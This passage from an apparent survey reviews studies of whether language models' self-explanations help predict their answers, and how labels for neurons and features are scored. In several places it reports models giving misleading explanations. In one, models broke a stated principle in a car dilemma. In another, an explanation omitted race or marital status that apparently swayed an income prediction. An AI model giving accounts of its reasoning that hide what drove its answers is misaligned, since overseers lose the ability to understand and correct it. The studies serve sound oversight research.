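The protocol's result depends heavily on which altered inputs the researchers choose. Mayne and colleagues describe three ways to choose badly, one of which is to change too little. Suppose the bank's model would approve an applicant only with less debt *and* another year in the job. If researchers changed only one of these at a time, the model would always refuse, and they could not tell whether the explanation had conveyed that both were necessary.

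Researchers can also produce inputs that make no sense, for example by inserting random words or changing one part of a medical record so that it contradicts another. Hase and Bansal's altered version of the "bittersweet" review described the film as "vibrant with devoid events". They defend such inputs by arguing that a model will respond to them somehow, and that people should be able to predict any of its behaviour. That is reasonable for some purposes, but a user who only gives the model normal reviews may not care how it handles nonsense.

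The third mistake is to test knowledge outside the explanation. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen, Zhong and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the predictor has to know both that the model compares weights and what weight it would assign to a dollar bill. There was no reason for the explanation to include the bill's weight.

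Mayne and colleagues avoid these problems by using real records, such as those of two patients who differ in at most two respects. This is harder with ordinary text, which may have no natural near-match. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) instead compares several ways of generating altered questions, including controlled edits.

The score also depends on how often the altered inputs change the model's answer. If the bank's model still refused 95 of 100 altered applications, a predictor could be right 95% of the time by always guessing "refuse", and even an excellent explanation could improve on that by at most 5 percentage points. Hase and Bansal therefore chose altered inputs so that the model's answer changed half the time.

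It is also risky to write the altered inputs to suit the explanation, as Chen, Zhong and colleagues did, because such inputs are good at testing what the explanation mentions but may miss what it leaves out. If the bank's model also reacts to postcodes, the explanation "debt exceeds 40% of income" could still get a perfect score on applications that all have the same postcode. In the 2023 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's developers and users should decide which altered inputs they care about. A regulator looking for discrimination would include changes of postcode.

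### What zero and negative scores mean

An empty explanation should produce a gain of about zero, but a good one can too. The table lists the main possible causes of a near-zero gain and a way to check each.

| Possible reason for a zero | How to check |
|---|---|
| The explanation is empty | See whether other explanations of the same answers help the same predictor on the same inputs |
| The predictor already knew what it contains | Repeat the test with a predictor who knows less |
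| The predictor cannot use explanations, or ignores them | Give it a correct explanation of a simple program whose rule is known |
| The altered inputs do not test the explanation | Count how many change something it mentions, and how many change the model's answer |
| It helps in some cases and misleads in others | Count the predictions that it changed from wrong to right, and from right to wrong |

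AI predictors make the third possibility a practical concern. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how other models would classify texts, such as short biographies by occupation. The predictors could study examples with explanations before making predictions about new texts. The explained models misclassified half of the new texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would have matched them 50% of the time.

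Predictors given only a task description and the category names matched the models more than 70% of the time on several sets of texts. To do that, they must have reproduced at least 40% of the models' mistakes. Explanations gave three of the four predictors little help, and the fourth usually did worse with them. In one comparison, one explanation associated dentists with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another listed only "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against the category. Both led to an average score of 0.712.

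Poché and colleagues suspect that the predictors were mostly classifying the texts themselves instead of working out what the other model would do. Explanations helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, which fits this suspicion. But the researchers cannot rule out that the explanations contained little useful information. Telling the predictors to imitate the other model generally made their predictions worse. The predictors were small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

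Hiding the names of the categories stops predictors from taking this shortcut but creates another. When the options were "Class_0" and "Class_1", the highest-scoring explanation just gave the category's real name, such as "surgeon". From it, the predictor learned what "Class_0" meant but nothing about how the model recognised surgeons. Poché and colleagues recommend including an uninformative explanation like this in any test with hidden names, using several predictors, and choosing many cases that the explained model gets wrong.

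A clearly negative gain suggests that an explanation is misleading rather than empty, as with GPT-5.2's principle about not taking active measures in the car dilemma. A small negative gain may just be noise, or a weak predictor may do worse because it has more text to process.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues deliberately produced misleading explanations by making models argue for the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38% on yes-or-no questions. A reader who trusted these explanations would have done worse than chance, but one who predicted the opposite of what they implied would have been right 62% of the time.

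## How much do models' explanations of their own answers reveal?

In the refused loan example, one sentence about debt removed three quarters of the predictor's errors. Self-explanations from real models help much less, and in one early test they didn't clearly help.

### An early benchmark

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, had GPT-4 predict how two other language models would answer yes-or-no questions on twelve safety-related topics, such as moral dilemmas, hiring and power seeking. They chose questions with no agreed right answer so that an explanation couldn't help GPT-4 just by teaching it the right answers. A text that teaches calculus, for example, would help GPT-4 predict how any competent model answers calculus questions, but it would explain nothing about that model.

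Each question came from a short scenario with five blanks, with 15 possible phrases for each. Some phrases appeared only in the test questions, so GPT-4 couldn't succeed just by recalling similar cases. Before each prediction, GPT-4 read ten similar practice questions with the model's answers. In some runs it also read explanations of those answers. Each explanation was either the model's own account of its reasoning, a similar question that the model had answered differently, or one of two measures of which words had influenced the answer.

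Averaged over the twelve topics, none of the four kinds of explanation led to better predictions than the ten answers alone. GPT-4's predictions did improve when Mills and colleagues gave it explanations they knew to be true, so it was able to use explanations. But the ten answers to similar questions may already have given it most of the information an explanation could provide. The models being explained were also small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters (the values set by training).

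### Eighteen newer models

Mayne and colleagues got a more positive result in 2026. They used 7,000 altered inputs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain records of people, which models used to judge whether a patient has heart disease or diabetes, whether breast cancer returned, whether an employee will leave, whether someone earns more than $50,000, and whether a bank customer opened a savings account. The seventh contains dilemmas for self-driving cars. Eighteen models answered the questions and explained their answers. Five models, some of them also among the eighteen, served as predictors.

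Earlier tests of self-explanations mostly relied on planted hints, such as the expert's choice in Eftekharizadeh's experiment. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model followed the hint without mentioning it, so they can't assess the explanations of a model that ignores the hints. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such hints reliably, and how Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eftekharizadeh found, however, that some models still follow hints.

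The table gives results for six of the 18 models, averaged over the five predictors.

| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
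| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions. The first two rows of the table show the lowest and highest scores. The highest score means that the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. Very small models gave poor explanations, but above a modest size there was no clear trend between size and score. Gemma 3 4B, which can run on a laptop, scored higher than every commercial model. Letting a model reason for longer before it answered made little difference.

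Even GPT-5.2 was right on only about 67% of the questions that had a right answer, so predicting the models' answers often meant predicting mistakes. The models rated their own confidence, and explanations of high-confidence answers brought a gain of 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 for low-confidence ones. High-confidence answers were not more accurate (57% were right, against 68% of low-confidence ones), so a high rating was a better sign that the explanation would help than that the answer was right.

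### Would any plausible explanation have done?

An explanation might improve a predictor's guesses without the predictor learning anything about the model. When the altered input did not change the model's answer, predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. A list of good reasons for an answer may persuade a predictor that the answer is unlikely to change, just as explanations made the judges in earlier experiments more willing to accept answers.

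Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. The predictors then tried again. No predictor came from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation. The table gives normalised gains for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
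|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations did better in every family, and none of the differences looks like chance. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had been there less than three years, while Sonnet stressed her low pay and junior post given her age and degree. In an altered version of her record, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted she would leave. All five predictors got both models' new answers right when they read the answering model's own explanation, and got both wrong when they read the other model's.

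That case is unusually clear. On average, another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictors was not specific to the model they were predicting. Some of it may have been informative, since models trained on similar text probably treat similar factors as causes of heart disease. The rest may have reassured the predictors that the answer was secure. Swapping explanations cannot separate these two effects, because both explanations argue for the same answer. A comparison with a placebic explanation of the same length, like those in the pension experiment, could separate them.

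Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining few points to self-knowledge, meaning that models have access to information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks. Being able to consult a reasoning trace that the outsider can't see can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma models write no trace and still had a small advantage, as did GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off. In their post, Mayne and colleagues add that a model may have learned about its own tendencies during training, without observing anything at the time of the decision.

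An even simpler possibility is that models have fairly stable opinions. If GPT-5.2 treats short service as the main reason people leave, it will probably mention this in its explanation and apply it to the next employee. It can do both without introspection. Someone who only wants to predict the next decision may not care which account is right. But if the explanations only express the model's opinions, they are unlikely to reveal influences it has no opinion about, such as a habit it picked up from its training data.

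### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Some explanations can make predictions worse even when explanations help on average. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B and about 6% to 9% for the commercial models. These figures somewhat overstate the harm because they include cases where some predictors would have been wrong anyway.

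The dilemma about four men and four women, in which GPT-5.2 broke its own stated principle, is one of these cases. The men were in the car, and the women were crossing on a red signal. Each group included two doctors and an executive. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the same principle and broke it in the same way. Neither model's explanation mentioned gender.

Both models may value women's lives more than men's, but each answered each version only once. In a similar dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily because it had to choose something. If both models had chosen at random, there would have been a one in four chance that both would switch, and the researchers picked this example out of thousands. Asking each question many times would show whether the preference is real.

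Another case looks more like ordinary discrimination. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white manager who had never married earned more than $50,000, and named her occupation as the main factor. It predicted that a black, divorced manager with an otherwise identical record did not earn more than $50,000. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, although at least one of them must have affected the predictions unless the model was inconsistent.

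Such omissions don't seem to be the main source of misleading explanations. Changing a person's race, sex or age in the income records did not make a misleading explanation more likely, but changing whether a cancer patient had received radiotherapy made one 83% more likely. At least in these datasets, the models seem to have had more trouble describing how they weigh technical details than disclosing prejudice.

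### What people learn from the same kind of text

All the predictors so far were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* instead had 28 students predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. In one example, GPT-4 has said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The task is to predict whether it would say the same if someone altered the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. GPT-4's explanation mentions the Oscars' shape and weight, but also their purpose and the risk of damaging them, so a reader can't tell which of these decided the answer.

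The students predicted correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of 14 predictions in 700 that could easily be chance. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Some of that increase may have come from seeing the same questions a second time, but the explanations still made the students much more confident without making them much more accurate. One student switched from a right answer to a wrong one because GPT-4's comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs seemed to imply something about police officers.

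Language models did the same task and appeared to gain far more from explanations, about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. But unlike the students, the models could skip questions, and the researchers counted skipped questions as wrong. In one typical comparison, explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 66.0% to 80.9%, mostly because it attempted 92% of the questions instead of 77%. On the questions it attempted, its accuracy rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. If it had guessed on the skipped questions and got half of them right, the gain would have been about 7 points instead of 15.

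A gain of seven points is close to what Mayne and colleagues found, and still more than the students gained. The students and the model predictor agreed on only about 60% of the questions they both answered, and random guessing would have produced 50%. Results with AI predictors may therefore be a poor guide to what a human overseer would learn from the same text.

### Explaining the model or explaining the passage

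*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by the same researchers, compares several kinds of explanation on questions about Wikipedia passages. Three small models answered one question about a passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to another question about it. Some explanations were the models' own, written before or after the answer. Others gave the part of the passage that had most influenced the answer, as measured by removing parts of the text and observing the effect. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

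| Explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning, written before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's justification, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluency clearly did not help. The quoted sentence probably helped more than the fluent version because it revealed more of the passage. The prompt for GPT-5 mini contained both questions and the model's first answer but not the passage, so an explanation could help just by revealing what the passage said. This also affects how we should read the rest of the table. In one example, the quoted sentence says that Arthur Woolf invented a way to reduce heating and cooling in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. The fluent version keeps only the patent,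 which was the answer to the first question, and drops the facts that might have answered another.

The models' reasoning probably helped in the same way. GPT-5 mini first guessed that a model asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded would answer 1890. It then learned from the model's reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Anyone who had read the passage would already have known that it doesn't mention an Eastern office.

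Reasoning borrowed from a different model was nearly as useful as the model's own, with an average gain of 19.6 points against 21.5. That is 91% of the benefit, about the same proportion as in the swap by Mayne and colleagues. For one of the models, however, it mattered which part of the passage was used. A randomly chosen sentence gave a gain of only 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential one.

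The large advantage of reasoning over later justifications may not hold in other settings either. Mayne and colleagues compared the two for the Qwen models and found that the explanations written for users were more useful than the reasoning traces. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the important points may have been harder to find in the traces. In the Wikipedia study, the "reasoning" was about 33 words long.

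### Summaries and medical advice

Most requests to a chatbot don't have a yes-or-no answer. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted the precision score to longer replies. They split an explanation into separate points, such as "include the key event" and "include relevant quotes", gave the model a new input to which all the points applied, and counted how many its reply followed.

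Human judges found that GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries followed 81% of the points in its explanations when it explained before answering and 89% when it explained afterwards. For medical advice, the figures were 51% and 59%. The gap between tasks was wider for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it explained first, with 93% for news summaries and 48% for medical advice, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skill-based tasks, such as summarising, better than tasks that depend on knowledge.

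The scores may instead reflect how much the explanations ruled out. Almost any news summary includes the key event, so a reader could predict that without an explanation, and the main results include no comparison with readers who saw no explanation. The researchers had also asked for high-level explanations of the summaries, whereas the medical explanations were more specific. In one, the model recommended an endoscopy or scan, a bacterial culture and a saline nasal wash for a blocked nose, but it suggested only the wash when another patient described similar symptoms. Two of the explanation's three points were wrong for the second patient, but they were specific enough to check.

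Some of the gap may also come from the method, because GPT-4 Turbo correctly split the summary explanations into points 96% of the time, but the medical ones only 57%.

### Task, altered inputs or predictor?

Simulatability gains depend on the predictor as well as the explanation, which accounts for a good part of the disagreement between these studies. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 points from explanations and the two stronger ones gained about 5, although the stronger ones made far fewer predictions. In the Wikipedia study, the gain from quoting an influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9 for the same model when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the predictor.

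For Qwen 3 32B, the normalised gain shrank as the altered records differed from the original in more ways. An explanation of one decision may be a good guide only to very similar cases.

But the task probably matters most. In the main experiment by Mayne and colleagues, the normalised gain was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the self-driving dilemmas. For the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma 3 models made predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4% for the 12-billion-parameter version. The researchers also tested two models on questions about social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent. The gain was 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B and 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B, compared with about 35% for both in the main experiment.

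Medical and employment records are a favourable case for self-explanations. Each record has only 8 to 13 entries, and the prompt asked the models to list the most important factors, so they almost had to name something that a predictor could use. The dilemmas and stereotype questions also used artificially generated variations instead of real records, which may have lowered their scores. Still, *ALMANACS* asked mainly about ethical and social judgements, and explanations didn't help there either. The small size of its models doesn't fully explain this, since Gemma 3 4B did well on the newer test. Self-explanations seem to reveal least about value judgements, where an overseer might most want to know what a model will do next.

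## Do scores for neuron and feature labels penalise vague labels?

Researchers can score a label for a neuron or feature much as they score a self-explanation. They give the label to a predictor, which uses it to predict activations inside the network instead of answers, and then compare the predictions with the actual activations. Whether a vague label scores lower depends largely on which text they use for the test.

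### Simulation scoring

OpenAI published the best-known score in 2023, together with its labels for GPT-2's neurons. The procedure, which Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) also describe in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, has five steps:

1. GPT-2 processes 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each (tokens are words or parts of words), and the researchers record every neuron's activation on every token.
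2. For each neuron, they pick the five excerpts that contain its highest activations.
3. GPT-4 reads these excerpts, with the activation next to each token, and writes a short label.
4. GPT-4 then acts as a "simulator". It reads only the label and some other excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
5. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

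If *a* stands for the real activations and *s* for the simulated ones, the formula is:

score = Σ(a − mean a)(s − mean s) ÷ √[Σ(a − mean a)² × Σ(s − mean s)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they are unrelated to it. The table compares three possible labels for an invented neuron that responds to pets, using a four-token text.

| | my | dog | chased | pigeons | Score |
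|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "pets" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted from "animals" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 40 ÷ √(48 × 100) = 0.58 |
| Predicted from "words" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | undefined |

The label "words" leads to the same prediction everywhere, so there is no variation to correlate and the label scores nothing. Simulation scoring therefore penalises labels that fit everything. But "animals" loses points only because the text mentions pigeons. If the text were "my dog chased me", "animals" would score 1, just like "pets".

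OpenAI's labels scored only about 0.15 on average, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, add that scores fell in deeper layers and for larger models. OpenAI's researchers also noticed that many labels were too broad. They raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and having it revise each label after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

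### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to predict an activation for every token, and sparse autoencoders can produce millions of features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) proposed tests based on yes-or-no questions, which need less compute. A feature is inactive on nearly all text, so they argued that a good label should mainly help someone tell the passages that activate it from those that don't.

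In detection, a scorer model uses the label to predict which passages in a set activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the scorer uses the label to predict whether those words activate the feature. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the scorer, scoring 100,000 features would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and about $3,600 by the cheapest form of simulation.

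Fuzzing and detection don't necessarily penalise "animals" as a label for a feature that activates on pets. EleutherAI, the research group that developed fuzzing, describes a version with 70 passages that all activate the feature. The correct words are marked in 50 of them and the wrong words in the other 20. Whether the label is "animals" or "pets", a scorer would accept a passage with "dog" marked and reject one with "chased" marked. The answers would differ only if a wrong mark happened to fall on a wild animal. Detection has the same problem if the inactive passages are a random sample, because few of them will mention wild animals such as bears or pigeons.

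Random samples can also contain too few active passages. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only 0.01% of tokens. A random test set would probably contain neither. The label "Socrates" would then seem perfectly accurate, because the scorer could answer "inactive" every time and be correct.

Yes-or-no questions also don't measure how strongly a feature responds. Zhang and Wang have the scorer rank three passages, one each with low, medium and high activation. They tested this on 80 artificial features. Each had a correct label and a false one that swapped the causes of high and medium activation. Ranking favoured the correct label for all 80, compared with 67 for a method that predicts activation on a fixed scale and at most 22 for yes-or-no methods.

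A label's breadth also depends on the passages its writer saw. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations were specific but missed many weaker ones. Labels based on the whole range of activations covered more cases, but some were too broad to mean much. A researcher who tested labels only on the strongest activations would not notice that the specific labels miss weaker ones.

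### When "animal" does as well as "pet"

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a small example to show how the choice of score can reward vagueness. A neuron sees six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and is active only on the three pets. They compare three scores:

recall = pictures where the neuron is active and the label fits ÷ pictures where the neuron is active

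precision = pictures where the neuron is active and the label fits ÷ pictures where the label fits

overlap = pictures where the neuron is active and the label fits ÷ pictures where either is true

| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correct label, "pet", has the same recall as "animal" and the same precision as "dog", so only overlap gives it the highest score. A common way to check a label is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits. This measures only recall, so "animal" would get a perfect score.

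Ratings can be much higher than simulation scores for this reason. Five of the researchers on Lee and colleagues' paper looked at the activations of some of GPT-2's more interpretable neurons and rated GPT-4's labels for them 4.4 out of 5 on average. Labels for neurons chosen in the same way had an average simulation score of only 0.23, although using a weaker simulator, GPT-3.5, may have lowered that score.

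Oikarinen and colleagues then devised two tests for the scores. Both start with a list of the inputs that contain the concept a neuron responds to. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the list, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the list with random inputs, to imitate a label that is too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. To pass, it had to fall by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of neurons, both real and idealised.

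Only five of the 18 scores passed:

- correlation
- cosine similarity, which is like correlation but does not subtract the averages
- overlap
- F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low
- the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the two across all possible cutoffs for counting a neuron as active

Most of the other scores failed because they work poorly for neurons that are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 passages, and those 10 are all about pets. The label "animals" fits those 10 and another 10 about wild animals.

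| Score | "Pets" | "Animals" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.999 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Overlap | 1 | 0.5 |

The label "animals" is wrong half the time when it predicts activity, but its accuracy is 99.9% because it correctly predicts no activity on the 9,980 passages without animals.

OpenAI used correlation, which is a sound choice by this standard, but the text it calculated the correlation on was a problem. Each score came from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. In the example above, five random passages would have only about a 0.5% chance of including any of the ten about wild animals. If they included none, "animals" and "pets" would get the same score.

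When Oikarinen and colleagues calculated correlation on this kind of mixture, it detected the extra labels for only 60% of real neurons, compared with 99.9% on an ordinary sample. They also tested all the scores on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those that give an image classifier's final answer. Correlation on an ordinary sample was the best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, scoring 0.88 out of 1, but on the mixed sample it scored only 0.66. Researchers use such mixtures because an ordinary sample has to be very large to include enough text that activates a rare feature.

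Oikarinen and colleagues got almost the same results when they repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories, so the results don't seem to depend on making labels too broad at random. They stress that a score could pass both tests and still be unreliable.

Having a language model write test sentences from the label creates the opposite bias. If the label is "dog", all the sentences will be about dogs and will activate the pet neuron, so the test won't reveal that the neuron also responds to cats.

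### How good were OpenAI's best labels?

About 1,700 of OpenAI's labels, the top 0.6%, had simulation scores of at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) measured the precision and recall of a random 300 of these.

To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron was active on them. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the activating words fitted the label. Average precision was 0.64, so the neurons were inactive on about a third of what their labels covered. Average recall was 0.50, so the labels missed half of what activated the neurons. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about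 Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day.

The recall figure arguably understates how well the labels did, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had written the labels from only the strongest activations. The same rule makes the precision figure stronger evidence against the labels, because even a very weak response to "Thursday" would have counted in the label's favour.

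The labels' average F1 was 0.56, far above the 0 that Huang and colleagues got when they paired labels with random neurons. But among the 300, labels with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1s (the correlation was −0.1). This suggests that a label scoring 0.95 is no safer to rely on than one scoring 0.8. It does not show that simulation scores are useless in general, because all these labels scored between 0.8 and 1.

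Some labels were hard to test because of how GPT-4 had worded them. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items", for example, could include all Italian food or just pizza toppings, and "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not cover question marks. A simulator may interpret such labels differently from a human reader. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations like these. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) similarly writes labels in a structured language.

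### What a unit responds to and what it does

A label can correctly describe what activates a neuron without describing what the neuron does, as with the neuron labelled "full stops". Huang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the labels identified neurons that GPT-2 *uses*.

One of their examples is the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They ran swaps like this on tasks such as converting units, choosing verb tenses and naming capitals. For each task, they swapped the activations of the neurons whose labels best matched the relevant concept, and compared the effect with doing the same to an equal number of random neurons.

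On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked no better than choosing them at random. The labels did beat random choice for numbers, but they still did much worse than a simple method that chose neurons by how well their activations tracked the relevant words. Someone who used the labels to decide which neurons to edit might therefore do about as well by choosing at random.

This does not prove that the labelled neurons have no effect. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer, and in the first layer, producing 80% of the effect took about 20% of the neurons. GPT-2 seems to spread each concept over hundreds of neurons, so part of the problem may be the choice to label individual neurons.

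A feature can also respond to one topic and make the model write about another. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on text about business and competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the input and output suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based only on what activates the feature would omit the connection to war.

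The researchers tested labels in two ways. In the input test, a language model reads a label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers turn the feature up while the model that contains it continues prompts such as "I think", and do the same with two random features. A judge then has to pick which of the three sets of texts matches the label, and would be right a third of the time by guessing.

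Gur-Arieh and colleagues also wrote labels from the model's output instead of its input. One method, VocabProj, finds the words that a feature directly promotes by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn activations into words. Another, TokenChange, amplifies the feature and records which words become more likely. GPT-4o mini then turned each list of words into a label.

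Labels based on input usually did better on the input test, and labels based on output did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining them generally gave the best results on both. For the Gemma 2 model, combined labels beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points. The labels do not always differ much, however. When the researchers compared 100 pairs of labels that had passed both tests, they judged 41 pairs similar and only 13 unrelated.

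Neither test penalises vague labels much. If a feature for pets is labelled "animals", the label could pass the input test with only one sentence about a dog among the five. It would also be enough to distinguish text about pets from two texts on random subjects in the output test. These tests can show that a label is relevant to what a feature does, but not that it is specific.

Paulo and colleagues use a different measure of effects on output, the intervention score. It is the increase in the probability a scorer model assigns to the label when it is given text written with the feature turned up instead of ordinary text. They compare interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough one would make the model repeat the same few words, and that effect would be trivially easy to describe. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. So a feature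 whose label scores poorly as a description of what activates it may still have an effect that is easy to describe. One feature they studied makes the model write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern.

### Separating the ways a label can fail

A single score doesn't show what is wrong with a label. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four:

| Score | Question |
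|---|---|
| Clarity | Do sentences written from the label activate the unit more than ordinary text does? |
| Responsiveness | Is the unit more active on natural text that fits the label than on text that doesn't? |
| Purity | Do the unit's strongest activations occur only on text that fits the label? |
| Faithfulness | Does changing the unit's activation make the model write more about what the label describes? |

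For example, one feature responded to the expression "under one's belt" but was labelled "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity because the passages that activated the feature contained the word, but it scored low on clarity because a model asked to write about belts wrote sentences that did not activate the feature. A label that was much too broad scored low on responsiveness and purity instead.

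Puri and colleagues also examined neuron labels for Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had chosen for their high simulation scores. Many of these labels had low purity. The top 10% by simulation score were only slightly better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Choosing labels by simulation score therefore did not remove those that left out much of what activated a neuron.

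The table gives average scores for labels that Puri and colleagues wrote for Gemma 2, a small model from Google.

| Unit | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

Faithfulness is the largest increase in matching text divided by the largest possible increase, like the normalised gain for self-explanations. A score of 0.01 means changing a neuron almost never made the model write about what its label described. Some of these neurons may work by suppressing a concept, which this score cannot detect. In another comparison, labels based on the words a feature promotes had the highest faithfulness (0.29, against 0.21 for labels based on input) but much lower clarity.

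None of the four scores compares a label with the labels of other features. McCann, who found the label "plural nouns" on 101 features, suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. This penalty is easy to compute but crude, since rewording the label as "nouns in the plural" would avoid it. It would also lower the scores of accurate labels when several features do the same thing, and Zhang and Wang found many features that write nearly the same direction into the model's activations.

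McCann's main proposal, discrimination scoring, is more promising. It finds the features whose activity is most similar to that of the labelled feature, then gives a judge pairs of texts. In each pair, one text activates the labelled feature and the other is chosen to represent a similar feature. The score is how often the judge decides that the label better fits the text that activates the labelled feature. The label "plural nouns" would score little better than chance if the similar features also responded to plural nouns.

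### Current practice

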